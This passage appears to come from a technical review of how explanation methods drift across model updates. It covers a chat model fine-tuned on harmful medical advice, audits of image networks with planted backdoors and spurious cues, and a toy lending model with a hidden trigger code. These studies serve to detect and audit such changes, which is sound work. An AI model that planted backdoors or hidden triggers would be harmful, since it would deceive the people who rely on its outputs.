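Kernel SHAP is the sampling version of SHAP that works with any model, and SmoothGrad averages the input gradient over many noisy copies of the input. Signed-set agreement is a very strict measure, so the low scores for three of the four methods in the first column are less alarming than they look. An input scores 1 if both models have the same top five features with the same signs, and 0 otherwise, even if only the fifth feature differs. A method that kept each feature with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, would score only 0.59 on average.

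Sign agreement gives partial credit, and by that measure Kernel SHAP kept 3.5 of the five features on average and the input gradient kept 2.75. The last column ignores membership of the top five and checks whether every feature in either list has the same sign in both models. Kernel SHAP passes on 79% of inputs, so even when its list changed, the features usually kept the same sign. LIME passes on only 16%. A reversed sign matters more to an applicant than a different fifth reason, because the applicant may have wasted a year on a feature that now counts in the opposite direction. I would therefore put more weight on LIME's 16% than on the 0.09 for Kernel SHAP.

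Some of the disagreement seen with LIME and Kernel SHAP must come from the explainers themselves, because both methods rely on sampling. Meyer and colleagues did not report reruns with the model fixed that would show how much. They attribute the weaker results for these methods mostly to the number of samples used in LIME.

SmoothGrad's explanations mostly stayed the same, but when they changed, they changed a lot. Ten per cent of inputs failed the strict test, and these must account for the whole shortfall of 0.06 in sign agreement, which means that only about two of the five features survived on those inputs. It would be useful to know whether the models' predictions also changed on them. Meyer and colleagues report that accuracy stayed about the same, but two models with equal accuracy can still disagree about many individual applicants. They also didn't test fidelity, so SmoothGrad's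 stability is not by itself a reason to prefer it.

Their theory favours weight decay and smoother activation functions, but the WHO results after retraining show that how much these help depends heavily on the measure. The right-hand column gives the signed-set agreement of the top three features, ranked by input gradient.

| Network | Average change in gradient | Signed-set agreement |
|---|---|---|
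| ReLU, no weight decay | 0.295 | 0.19 |
| ReLU, weight decay 0.001 | 0.150 | 0.18 |
| ReLU, weight decay 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.30 |
| Softplus (β = 5), weight decay 0.001 | 0.076 | 0.39 |

The first increase in weight decay halves the change in the gradient but leaves agreement on the top three features unchanged. The next increase cuts the change by a factor of 50, but agreement rises only from 0.18 to 0.30. Most of that reduction probably comes from weight decay shrinking the gradients themselves. Softplus reduces the change far less but improves agreement more, so lowering curvature looks like the better option when explanations are shown as a list of reasons. Test accuracy was between 91% and 94% for all four networks.

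Meyer and colleagues also recommend fine-tuning over retraining. On WHO, with ReLU and weight decay of 0.001, retraining moved the parameters more than twice as far as fine-tuning did (3.50 against 1.53). But the average change in the gradient was 0.150 with retraining and 0.122 with fine-tuning, a difference well within the spread between trials. The original models also trained for 4,000 passes through the data in one experiment and 80 in the other, so the starting point was not the only difference between the two. These results are weak evidence that fine-tuning preserves explanations, even if it keeps the parameters closer to their original values.

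On HELOC, higher learning rates, smaller batches and longer training of the original model made explanations less stable. Limiting the complexity of decision trees, random forests and XGBoost models had mixed effects.

### Changing a model's settings

Unlike these experiments, *Delta-Audit* by Hemmat and Fatemi compares the change in an explanation with the change in the model's output on the same input. They trained five families of model on three small datasets (Breast Cancer, Wine and Digits), with three pairs of old and new settings per family, giving 45 comparisons. Some of the changes in settings affect how the model generalizes, such as a new kernel for a support vector machine (SVM) or a depth limit for a random forest. Others are meant to be cosmetic, such as a different search algorithm for finding nearest neighbours.

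Their main measure is behaviour-attribution coupling. For each test input, they sum the absolute delta attributions of all features and compute the absolute change in the model's score for one class. The coupling is the correlation between these two numbers across inputs. They also report the conservation error (the gap between the summed deltas and the change in score), top-ten overlap and Jensen-Shannon divergence.

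In the best cases the coupling is almost perfect, reaching 0.998 when an SVM on Breast Cancer switches from a polynomial to a radial kernel and 0.997 when a random forest on Digits changes how many features it considers at each split. In five cosmetic pairs, the old and new top-ten lists are identical and the conservation error is zero. Hemmat and Fatemi conclude that delta attributions can separate harmless updates from ones that change behaviour.

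The averages are much less impressive. Each row covers nine comparisons, with the standard deviation after the ± sign:

| Model family | Average total delta | Average coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 36.2 | 0.81 ± 0.32 |
| Support vector machine | 2.2 | 0.44 ± 0.46 |
| Nearest neighbours | 19.4 | 0.42 ± 0.37 |
| Logistic regression | 4.2 | 0.39 ± 0.40 |
| Gradient boosting | 9.3 | 0.17 ± 0.39 |

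The average over all 45 is 0.45. Deepening the trees in a gradient boosting model on the Wine dataset changed the attributions by a total of 9.5, with a coupling of 0.04.

Even a high coupling is weaker evidence than it seems, because both sides of the correlation contain the same number. If x₋ⱼ is the input with feature j set to its baseline, the occlusion delta for feature j is

Δφⱼ = Δf(x) − Δf(x₋ⱼ)

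and the change in output, Δf(x), appears in every feature's delta. Suppose an update changes the output at real inputs but not when any feature is at its baseline. Every feature then has the same delta, Δf(x), and the coupling is exactly 1, although the deltas give no hint of which features were responsible. With 30 features, their sum overstates the change in output by a factor of 30. Something like this seems to happen in the forests. When Hemmat and Fatemi limited tree depth on Breast Cancer, the coupling was 0.94, but the conservation error was 62 on a total delta of 79.

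A fairer test would use attributions to predict something not used to compute them, such as how the output changes when a tester alters several features at once.

The cosmetic pairs have a different problem, because the old and new models are the same. Three of the five change only the algorithm that finds the nearest neighbours, and both algorithms find the same ones. The fourth changes the number of features that a forest considers at each split from the square root of the total to its base-2 logarithm. With Wine's 13 features, both rules round down to 3. The fifth switches an SVM's gamma setting between two scikit-learn formulas that give the same value when every feature has a variance of 1, as they all do here after standardization. Hemmat and Fatemi rightly call these pairs sanity checks. They show that the code returns zero when nothing has changed, but not that a small change produces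 a small delta.

The gamma pair on Wine is also among their highest couplings, at 0.956. The two formulas should agree there too, so this correlation presumably reflects numerical noise. Correlation does not depend on scale, so a coupling can be near 1 even when the attributions and outputs have hardly changed.

Comparisons between model families are also unsafe, because the scores have different units. Hemmat and Fatemi explain the margin for SVMs and log-odds for forests and nearest neighbours. If all five nearest neighbours of an input belong to one class, that class has a probability of 1, and the small constant that keeps the logarithm finite (10⁻⁹) gives log-odds of about 20.7. If the new version uses ten neighbours and one disagrees, the probability is 0.9 and the log-odds are 2.2, so the score falls by 18.5 even though the prediction is the same. This may explain much of why forests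 and nearest neighbours have the largest deltas.

Every run used seed 42, so the results do not measure how much attributions vary between seeds. One pair of models gives a rough idea of that variation, because going from 100 to 300 trees leaves a random forest's method unchanged and mostly averages out randomness in the votes. Adding the trees moved the attributions by 39 on Breast Cancer and 43 on Digits, compared with 79 and 60 for limiting the depth. On Wine it moved them by 30, nearly three times as much as the depth limit did, so an auditor who saw only the size of the delta would have worried about the wrong update.

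Hemmat and Fatemi suggest default thresholds for software teams. For example, they classify an update as risky if the coupling is below 0.2 and the delta is medium or large, or if the Jensen-Shannon divergence is above 0.15. They had no independent record of which updates were harmful, so the thresholds' error rates are unknown.

### Comparing drift with seed variation

An update audit needs to compare the drift between two versions with the variation within each version. Suppose the lender's applicant has a score of 2 for income under the old model and 1 under the new one, and that retraining either version with a new seed moves this score by a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference between one old model and one new model has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2 = 0.71, so seeds alone would produce a change of at least 1 about 16% of the time. If the lender trains five models of each version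 and the averages differ by 1, the standard error of that difference is only 0.32, so seeds alone are unlikely to explain it.

The same idea works for top-k overlap or any other measure of drift. The lender computes the distance between each pair of the ten models and checks whether models from different versions are further apart than models from the same version. There are 126 ways to divide ten models into two groups of five, so the real division would give the largest gap by chance less than 1% of the time. The lender should run the same test on the models' outputs.

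The conclusions the audit can support depend on which sources of randomness it controls. Explainer noise is a nuisance in every case, but training randomness produces models that actually differ. If the lender has replaced one model with another, an applicant who acted on the old explanation is affected whether the cause was new data or a new seed. Seed variation matters for finding the cause. If the drift is no larger than a new seed would produce, the lender has no grounds for blaming the new data, and going back to the old data may not restore the old explanations.

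Caraker and colleagues propose a check for single pairs of features that requires at least five models of one version. They divide the average gap between the two features' importance by its standard error and treat the order as unreliable if the result is below 1.96. If two features fail this check in the old version, a swap after an update is little evidence of a real change. Passing is less informative, because the standard error shrinks as the number of models grows. With 25 models, an average gap of half a standard deviation gives 2.5, which passes, yet about 31% of individual models would still rank the two features in the opposite order. An audit should therefore also report how often the order flips.

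Some models do not vary with the random seed. Caraker and colleagues found that XGBoost gives identical rankings for all 50 seeds if it uses every row and every feature for each tree. When they trained it on 50 random subsets containing 80% of the rows, 45 pairs of features became unstable. Unless a team with a deterministic model resamples its training data in this way, it will treat every difference between versions as meaningful.

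Researchers have compared drift against reference seeds for image models with a planted change, but Meyer and colleagues and Hemmat and Fatemi did not make this comparison for the tabular models described here. One obstacle is computing time. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain one model's predictions for 9,000 borrowers, so ten models would take about ten days. Using a random sample of 500 borrowers would reduce the total for all ten to about 13 hours.

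## Experiments that fine-tune language models and other neural networks

The tabular models in the previous experiments return one score per person, so there is little doubt about which output to explain. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and fine-tuning usually changes the text. Anyone comparing attributions before and after fine-tuning therefore has to choose which output to explain, and the result can depend heavily on that choice.

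### Choosing the output to explain

Suppose a health chatbot answers a question about chest pain with "call an ambulance" before an update and "get some rest" afterwards. If an auditor explains each version on its own answer, the two attributions concern different texts. Let A(M, r) be the scores of the prompt's words when the output is response r and the model is M. Then

A(new, r_new) − A(old, r_old) = [A(new, r_old) − A(old, r_old)] + [A(new, r_new) − A(new, r_old)]

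The first bracket is the delta attribution for one response and reflects a change in how the model uses the prompt. The second is the effect of switching to a different response with the model fixed. Two copies of the same model can give different answers if they sample tokens at random, and their attributions will then differ even though the first bracket is zero.

The auditor can isolate the first bracket because a language model assigns a probability to any text, including text it would not have written. The log-probability of a response y to a prompt x is the sum over its tokens:

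log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

An auditor can give both versions of the model the same prompt and response, and measure how much each word of the prompt contributes to the response's log-probability.

In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) argues that attribution scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until the researcher specifies five things: the score (such as a logit or a probability), what stays fixed, the output, the process that generates it, and which features are eligible to receive attribution. Eligibility matters because each generated token becomes an input for the next one. Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to answers that OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model, gave to 120 general-knowledge questions. When every token was eligible, the model's own earlier output received 29% of the total attribution and the question received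 25%. The system prompt received 10%, and the formatting tokens of the chat template received the other 36%.

The question also shaped the earlier output that helps to predict the next token, so these shares don't show that the question hardly mattered. Nguyen calls that mistaken inference the self-attribution fallacy. It is a particular risk when comparing versions, because a model fine-tuned to write longer answers has more of its own text to draw on, and this alone could lower the prompt's share.

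Nguyen also changed one choice at a time and compared the resulting rankings of the prompt's tokens:

| Change | Rank correlation | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Generated text no longer eligible | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Logit replaced by log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit replaced by probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability replaced by probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The model is the same in every row. A rank correlation of 0.6 between two versions of a model would therefore be poor evidence of a change if the auditor had also switched from logits to log-probabilities.

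The last row looks odd because a token's probability rises whenever its log-probability does. The slope of p is p times the slope of log p, so at any single input the two slopes rank the features identically. But Integrated Gradients adds up slopes along a path, and using the probability gives most weight to the parts of the path where the model is confident. Fine-tuning often changes how confident a model is, so this weighting can differ between versions. Log-probability avoids both this problem and the arbitrary shifts in logits that Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out.

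Both versions also need the same chat template and system prompt, since template tokens can receive a third of the attribution. If the versions split text into tokens differently, researchers must add up the token scores for each word before comparing them. The baseline usually replaces each token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it) with a vector of zeros. If fine-tuning changes the embeddings, their positions relative to this fixed baseline change too.

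OLMoE poses a further complication because it is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. The router's choices change abruptly along the path from baseline to input, and gradients don't capture these jumps. The scores therefore failed to add up to the change in output, with a median gap of 121% of that change at 50 steps along the path and 47% at 200. When Nguyen fixed the router's choices at those for the actual input, the gap at 200 steps fell to 17%. Even a 17% error in each version could hide a modest delta. The rankings were still useful, since deleting tokens from the highest-ranked down beat deleting them in random order for 91% of outputs.

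### A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice

Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Behavioral Shifts in Large Language Models Requires a Comparative Approach*, combined attributions with a measured change in behaviour, a control model and a causal test. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small chat model with 24 layers, on harmful medical advice. As a placebo, they fine-tuned another copy in the same way on correct medical advice. Their evaluation set has 150 requests for advice, 93 of which describe urgent situations. They searched the answers to these 93 for phrases that recommend urgent care.

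| Model | Answers recommending urgent care |
|---|---|
| Original | 29.0% |
| Fine-tuned on bad advice | 10.8% |
| Placebo, fine-tuned on good advice | 36.6% |
| Bad-advice model with layer 22 from the original | 22.6% |
| Bad-advice model with layer 3 from the original | 7.5% |
| Original with layer 22 from the bad-advice model | 10.8% |

The rate fell by 18.3 points, from 29.0% to 10.8% (95% confidence interval 8.6 to 29.0). Three fine-tuning runs with different seeds gave rates between 8.6% and 10.8%, so seed variation doesn't explain the fall. The placebo's rise of 7.5 points is compatible with no change (−4.3 to 18.3), while the gap between the two fine-tuned models is 25.8 points (14.0 to 37.6). The content of the bad advice therefore caused the fall, rather than fine-tuning on medical text. The original model's rate of 29% is low for urgent cases, but that matters little for the comparison.

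Ciaperoni and colleagues used Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros. The word "mild" gained more attribution than any other token in all three fine-tuning runs. "Headache" had the highest score in the fine-tuned model but gained less, so an auditor who examined only that model, without subtracting the old attributions, would have picked out "headache" instead of "mild".

The evidence for "mild" is much weaker than the evidence for the change in behaviour, and it comes from one representative prompt. The three runs show that the result for this prompt doesn't depend on the training seed, but they don't show whether it extends to other prompts. The paper gives the placebo's rates alongside the harmful model's but gives no token scores for the placebo, so medical fine-tuning of any kind might have raised the score for "mild".

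The February 2026 version of the paper holds the response fixed by explaining the log-likelihood of the original model's answer under both models. A later version gives the formula for the difference without specifying the response. Fixing the response removes the effect of changed text, but the scores then concern only the old answer. They show that "mild" contributes more to the probability of the original advice than it used to, but not which words made the harmful advice likely. To find those words, researchers could explain log p(harmful answer) − log p(original answer) under both models, which keeps the output fixed and shows which words favour one answer over the other.

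### What the patching test adds

Activation patching replaces some of a network's internal values during a run with values from another run. Ciaperoni and colleagues found that the original and fine-tuned models' internal representations differed most at layer 22. They then replaced the fine-tuned model's output at that layer with the original model's output for the same text at every step of generation. This raised the urgent-care rate by 11.8 points (interval 2.2 to 20.4), about two thirds of what fine-tuning had removed. The reverse patch lowered the original model's rate to 10.8%, the same as the fine-tuned model's. Patching layer 22 in the placebo didn't raise its rate.

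The intervention changed the behaviour itself, so it provides causal evidence that attributions can't. The evidence about layer 22 in particular is weaker. If the replacement covers every token position, the patched model is equivalent to the original's first 22 layers followed by the fine-tuned model's last two. The recovery then shows that changes somewhere in the first 22 layers account for most of the effect. The control patch at layer 3 replaces the computation of only three layers, so it was bound to have less influence. Ciaperoni and colleagues note that patching the final layer trivially reproduces the original's output, and the same concern applies, less strongly, two layers earlier. Patching every layer in turn would show where the recovery starts.

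They repeated the analysis on three larger models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Patching again moved the answers towards the original model's, but choosing which layer to patch took more judgement. The usual similarity measure selected the last layer in all three, so they switched to a standardized version. For one model, they rejected the layer with the lowest similarity because patching it produced garbled text.

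Patching also doesn't test whether the model relies more on "mild". A direct test would remove the word from many prompts and compare the effect on each version's advice. Ciaperoni and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama-3.1-8B, whose urgent-care rate fell from 46.2% to 2.2% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Adding "but it's probably something serious" to each of the 93 urgent prompts raised the original model's rate by between 2.2 and 17.2 points, but raised the fine-tuned model's rate only from 2.2% to 3.2%.

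Neither the model fine-tuned on bad medical advice nor a placebo model fine-tuned on creative writing responded significantly to warnings. Their responses differed by only 3.2 points (the interval runs from 12.9 in one direction to 7.5 in the other). Ciaperoni and colleagues conclude that the loss of sensitivity isn't specific to the medical fine-tuning. The data may not support that conclusion, because the placebo's interval, −4.3 to 12.9, overlaps most of the original model's, and with 93 prompts the experiment can't establish that creative writing reduced sensitivity.

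### The case for explaining the transition

Ciaperoni and colleagues use these experiments to argue that researchers should explain the change between model versions after an update. They define a behavioural shift as a change in a chosen measure, such as the urgent-care rate, that exceeds a threshold set in advance. A comparative explanation contrasts the two versions under matched conditions. They want such explanations to remain consistent across seeds and paraphrased prompts, to differ from what a placebo produces, and to yield predictions that researchers can test by intervening on the model.

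The paper responds to the objection that existing methods already suffice because anyone can explain each version separately. It argues that a good explanation of one model need not identify what an update added or amplified, and the contrast between "headache" and "mild" supports this. However, its comparative attribution is the difference between two ordinary attributions, so existing explainers do suffice for the calculation. The proposal's substantial addition is the experimental design, especially the placebo, without which the Llama result could easily have misled someone.

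They also argue that testing behaviour is not enough, because tests detect a shift only after it has happened and give little guidance on how to fix it or foresee the next one. Their patching results suggest where to intervene, and in a further test they made the fine-tuned model's advice more reasonable by shifting its layer-22 activations in one direction. The claim about foresight has less support because they didn't examine intermediate checkpoints, so it is unknown whether any internal sign appeared before the advice got worse. A developer who only needed to avoid harm could have measured the urgent-care rate and kept the old model.

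### Drift from one epoch to the next

Dhayalkar did compare intermediate checkpoints, in small text classifiers. The idea is that attributions change a lot early in fine-tuning and then settle, which might indicate when a model has fixed on its evidence. For each input, the drift at epoch t (the t-th pass through the training data) is 1 minus the rank correlation between that epoch's absolute token scores and the previous epoch's. Averaging over 500 fixed validation examples gives Dₜ. The "Reasoning Stabilization Point" is the first epoch t for which

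(Dₜ + Dₜ₊₁)/2 ≤ median(D₂, …, D₅)

Dhayalkar fine-tuned two small language models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, for five epochs each. The tasks were classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) and judging whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI). Dhayalkar computed attributions with gradient × input for the correct label, so the output being explained stayed the same throughout. Across three seeds, the attributions in every run stabilized at epoch 3, when accuracy was 0.2 to 1.0 points below its peak.

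That agreement is less impressive than it looks, because any steadily falling curve gives the same answer. If D₂ > D₃ > D₄ > D₅, the median is (D₃ + D₄)/2. Epoch 2 fails the test because its average, (D₂ + D₃)/2, is larger, and epoch 3 passes because its average is exactly the median. A run with drifts of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 stabilizes at epoch 3 by this definition, and so does one with drifts ten times smaller. Calculating the threshold also requires the whole run, so the method can be used to choose among saved checkpoints but not to decide when to stop training.

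In a second experiment, Dhayalkar added a shortcut by putting a special token that matched the label at the start of 80% of the training examples and none of the validation examples. On 200 training examples with the token, its share of the attribution peaked near epoch 3, while validation accuracy stayed high. This suggests that attributions can reveal a shortcut, but computing the token's share requires knowing which token to look for. The stabilization point was epoch 3 with or without the shortcut, so it did not reveal the shortcut. A checkpoint chosen at that point would have been near the peak of the model's apparent reliance on the token.

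Peak validation accuracy was also 1.3 to 4.4 points lower than in the runs without the shortcut, although a developer with no clean run for comparison wouldn't know that. The experiment didn't remove the token and measure how the predictions changed, which would have tested reliance on it directly.

### Continual learning

Fine-tuning on a sequence of tasks can make a network forget the earlier ones. In *Drifting explanations in continual learning*, Cossu, Spinnato and colleagues (2024) tested whether explanations degrade in the same way. Their networks learned ten classes of images or spoken words, two at a time. They compared each network with an offline model of the same architecture, trained on all ten classes at once. Their training strategies were naive fine-tuning, which uses only the new data, and Experience Replay and Gradient-based Sample Selection, which keep some old examples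 and mix them into later training.

Their main measure of explanation drift, computed for one class at a time, is

ED = (1/K) × (Σ max(0, Sᵢ) − Σ max(0, Jᵢ))²

where S and J are the attributions from the continually trained and offline models, and K is the number of features. For the first class learned from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, naive fine-tuning had an ED of 128.5 with SHAP, and Experience Replay reduced it to 0.01.

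But ED compares only the totals of the positive scores, so it could be zero even if all the attribution moved from an animal to the background. A second measure puts both maps on the same scale, averages the scores over patches of 4 × 4 pixels, and compares the maps patch by patch. By that measure, replay improved the same case only from 0.28 to 0.26, which suggests that it barely restored the location of the attribution, although it restored the amount almost completely.

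The SHAP totals probably reflect forgetting itself, because they track the network's output and tend to change when it stops predicting a class. Naive fine-tuning left the networks with an accuracy of about 20% on ten classes, as if they recognized only the last two. The drift does accompany a change in behaviour here, but measuring accuracy would have revealed that change more easily.

Models with similar accuracy can differ in how much their explanations drift. With Experience Replay on spoken words, an LSTM (a recurrent network trained in full) reached 90% accuracy, and an echo state network, which trains only its output layer, reached 94%. For the first class, the LSTM's patch-based drift from its offline model was 0.52, compared with 0.08 for the echo state network. Cossu and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor proxy for the quality of an explanation. They acknowledge that different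 training runs can lead to different explanations even without continual learning. Comparing the LSTM's offline model with a second one trained from a new seed would have shown how much of the drift continual learning caused.

Some methods try to prevent this drift during training. Cossu and colleagues describe an earlier method by Ebrahimi and colleagues that stores an explanation with each old example and penalizes later departures from it. The method in *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (2026) instead identifies recognizable parts of an image, such as a curved beak, before training begins and ties the attributions to them. Such methods may help a network remember, but they make drift a less reliable warning of changed behaviour, because training can keep a gradient-based attribution stable even when the behaviour changes.

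### Quantization

Quantization lowers the precision of a network's parameters, often without retraining, so that the network can run on cheaper hardware. Lin and colleagues predicted that accurate quantization should preserve attributions. In *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026) tested five image networks on two tasks, telling pizza from steak and bikes from bicycles. They reduced the parameters from 32 bits to 8 and then 4, and correlated the explanations with those of the full-precision network. Grad-CAM, one of their two explainers, uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to highlight regions of the image.

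| Network | LIME, 8 bits | LIME, 4 bits | Grad-CAM, 8 bits | Grad-CAM, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| VGG19 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| ResNet18 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

Rabbi and colleagues report only a marginal loss of accuracy, and conclude that accuracy is not a reliable guide to whether explanations stay the same. This is consistent with the bound from Lin and colleagues, which requires the outputs to stay close on every input that the explainer evaluates. Accuracy on a two-class task measures that closeness only coarsely. In one example image, EfficientNet-B0's confidence fell from 0.92 to 0.54 at 8 bits, but the predicted class stayed the same. LIME also evaluates perturbed images, on which the networks may have disagreed more. Some of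 the difference in explanations could also be sampling noise, which a second run of LIME on the full-precision network would measure.

The quantized networks' explanations scored about as well as those of the original networks on a fidelity test that removes or restores the highest-ranked pixels. For EfficientNet-B0 with LIME, the score was 0.156 at full precision and 0.141 at 4 bits, although the two sets of maps had a correlation of only 0.11. Each map may accurately reflect its own network, or the test may not be sensitive enough to tell a good map from a mediocre one. Scoring a random order of pixels would help to decide between these explanations.

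Explanations differed most on images that the full-precision network classified correctly and the quantized one got wrong. The average Grad-CAM correlations were all negative, between −0.05 and −0.63 at 8 bits. Rabbi and colleagues take this to mean that the errors occur because the quantized network uses different parts of the image. But they don't state which class the maps explain. If each map explains its own network's prediction, one might show evidence for pizza and the other for steak, and maps for two different classes would be expected to correlate negatively even if they came from a single network. Explaining the same class for both networks would remove the ambiguity, just as explaining the same response does for language models.

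*Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) includes a small experiment that prompts quantized language models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to identify the important words in their own input. The average fidelity of these self-reports fell after quantization, especially in smaller models. This differs from drift in a computed attribution, because quantization may have impaired the models' ability to describe their reasoning, whether or not it changed the reasoning itself.

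### Comparing internal features

Attributions show changes only on the prompts that someone tests. In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) look for unexpected side effects of fine-tuning by comparing the internal features of the original and fine-tuned models on general text. Their method, MNEME, trains a network called a crosscoder. The crosscoder learns one shared set of features from both models' activations and reconstructs each model's activations from it. The method uses about 200 million tokens and produces around 100,000 features. Another language model describes each feature in words, and MNEME estimates whether fine-tuning strengthened or weakened it.

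In one experiment, Kassem and colleagues fine-tuned a model on insecure code, which also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then used MNEME, a method that doesn't use the fine-tuning data, to predict which academic subjects the model had become worse at. MNEME flagged 63% of the affected subjects, and 91.5% of the subjects it flagged were affected.

The results for harmful behaviour are harder to judge. On the same model, MNEME's accuracy and recall were both 68.2% and its precision was 100%. This combination is possible only if every case in the test was a true side effect, so false alarms were impossible and a method that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The tests on models that had become too willing to obey harmful requests also contained only true side effects. In one of these tests, on a model fine-tuned with an ordinary instruction dataset, GPT-4o scored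 94.1% by guessing the side effects from the type of fine-tuning alone, while MNEME scored 92.9%.

Feature labels can also be misleading. Ciaperoni and colleagues compared internal features in their medical models and found that fine-tuning on bad advice weakened one labelled "Acute Injuries, Burns & Toxic Exposures" but strengthened another labelled "Poisoning, Overdose & Traumatic Injury Emergencies". It would be hard to guess from the labels alone which model was less likely to send someone to hospital.

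Kassem and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational, and evidence from delta attributions is correlational too. A crosscoder can help researchers decide where to look when nobody knows what an update affected, but it needs access to the model's activations and a lot of computation. Once there is a specific behaviour to investigate, attributions can suggest which words to remove or replace, and the change in the model's answers then shows whether the suggestion was right.

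## Tests with a known, planted change in behaviour

Researchers can measure how often attributions miss a change by planting the change themselves. Ordinary updates don't allow this because nobody has an independent record of everything that changed. Researchers train a model with a known abnormality, such as reliance on a watermark, and check whether its attributions stand out from those of normal models. The models fine-tuned on bad medical advice also had a planted change, but a few models and one representative prompt aren't enough to estimate the rate of missed changes.

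### Twelve normal models and 24 abnormal ones

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, ran this test on ResNet-50, a standard image network, with the ImageNet dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained 12 reference models that differed only in their random seed, and compared them with 24 abnormal models of seven types:

- **Smoothing (3 models):** the training images had random noise added.
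- **Adversarial training (6):** the training images had small alterations designed to cause errors.
- **Shape bias (1):** the training images had altered textures, so the model relied more on shapes.
- **Backdoor (6):** a pattern of pixels, called the trigger, makes the model output a class chosen by the attacker.
- **Spurious cue (4):** the number of the correct class appeared in the corner of 10%, 30%, 50% or 100% of the training images.
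- **Missing class (3):** the training data had no backpacks, no academic gowns or no Welsh springer spaniels.
- **Blurred faces (1):** the training images had all faces blurred.

Most models of the first three types are noticeably less accurate on ordinary images. The others mostly keep their accuracy and behave differently only on particular inputs.

For each image, Denain and Steinhardt compute an anomaly score:

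A = (average distance from the audited model's map to the 12 reference maps) / (average distance between two reference maps)

The distance, LPIPS, uses another network's activations to approximate how different two pictures look to people. A score near 1 means the audited model differs from the references about as much as they differ from each other. Denain and Steinhardt average the score over 50 random test images and flag a model if its average is higher than that of every reference model, so the test accounts for seed variation. The table shows how many models each method flagged.

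| Type (number of models) | Guided backpropagation | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Shape bias (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial training (6) | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Backdoor (6) | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spurious cue (4) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Missing class (3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blurred faces (1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

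Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the maps from guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM. Caricatures are synthetic images, not attributions, and show what a layer of the network responds to in the input.

All five methods flagged every model with smoothing or shape bias, but a plain accuracy test would have caught these too. The methods did much worse on the other types. Integrated Gradients flagged all four models with a spurious cue but only one of the six with a backdoor. No method flagged any model with a missing class, although those models get every image of that class wrong, which a table of accuracy by class would show.

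### The false-alarm rate

If the models are exchangeable, meaning that only chance distinguishes a new one from the rest, a 13th normal model is equally likely to take any rank among the references. It would therefore have the highest score about one time in 13, or 7.7%. The figure is approximate because the same 12 models both define what is normal and set the threshold. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) rank inputs in a similar way in *Which Modality Decides?* and note that reusing the reference data like this gives up the formal guarantee that separate calibration data would provide.

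Some of the detections in the table could therefore be luck. If the six backdoored models were no different from the references, one of the six would have the highest of the 18 scores a third of the time. The single detection by Integrated Gradients is very weak evidence that the method responds to backdoors on ordinary images. Its result for the spurious cue is much stronger evidence, because four normal models would all outrank 12 references by chance only once in 1,820 tries.

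Denain and Steinhardt also repeated the test with two other versions of LPIPS, and the attribution methods then flagged a missing-class model three times. But this made 48 tests in total (four methods, three versions of LPIPS, and four models with a missing class or blurred faces), so chance alone would produce three or four detections.

With 12 references, the false-alarm rate can't go below one in 13. An auditor who wants a rate of 5% needs 19 references, and one who wants 1% needs 99.

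The test is also easier than a real audit. A real update usually changes the training data or settings as well as the seed, so references that vary only in seed would make many harmless updates look abnormal. More varied references would reduce these false alarms but hide more real changes. Half of the backdoors involved altering 30% to 50% of the training images, which should make them fairly easy to find. Denain and Steinhardt made the test easy on purpose, so that failures would be strong evidence against a method.

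### The choice of test images

Most of the models that the test missed behave normally on ordinary images, and the test used only those. For example, a random sample of 50 images from 1,000 classes has only about a 5% chance of including a backpack.

Checking more ordinary inputs may not reveal a backdoor. Suppose the lender's new model is still 2x₁ + x₂, except that it gives a risk score of 0 to anyone who enters the code 999 in a third field, x₃. Nobody in the background data has entered it. For an applicant with values (2, 2) and no code, none of the inputs that SHAP evaluates contains the code. Both versions give the same outputs on all of them, so the Shapley values stay at (2, 1, 0). Shapley values also stay the same for every other applicant without the code. If this applicant enters 999, the new model's score falls from 6 to 0 and the Shapley values become (1, 0.5, −4.5).

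The attribution reveals the backdoor immediately, but only on an input that triggers it. This is the reverse of the mathematical cases in which attributions drift while behaviour on real inputs stays the same. But planting a real backdoor can also change how the network processes ordinary images, which may be why guided backpropagation flagged four of the six.

In a second test, Denain and Steinhardt supplied the affected inputs themselves. They took 40 ordinary images and 40 on which the abnormal model behaves differently, such as images with the trigger, and compared their anomaly scores. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a random affected image scores higher than a random ordinary one. With 80 images, an AUROC between 0.4 and 0.6 is indistinguishable from chance, which is 0.5.

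| Type | Guided backpropagation | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
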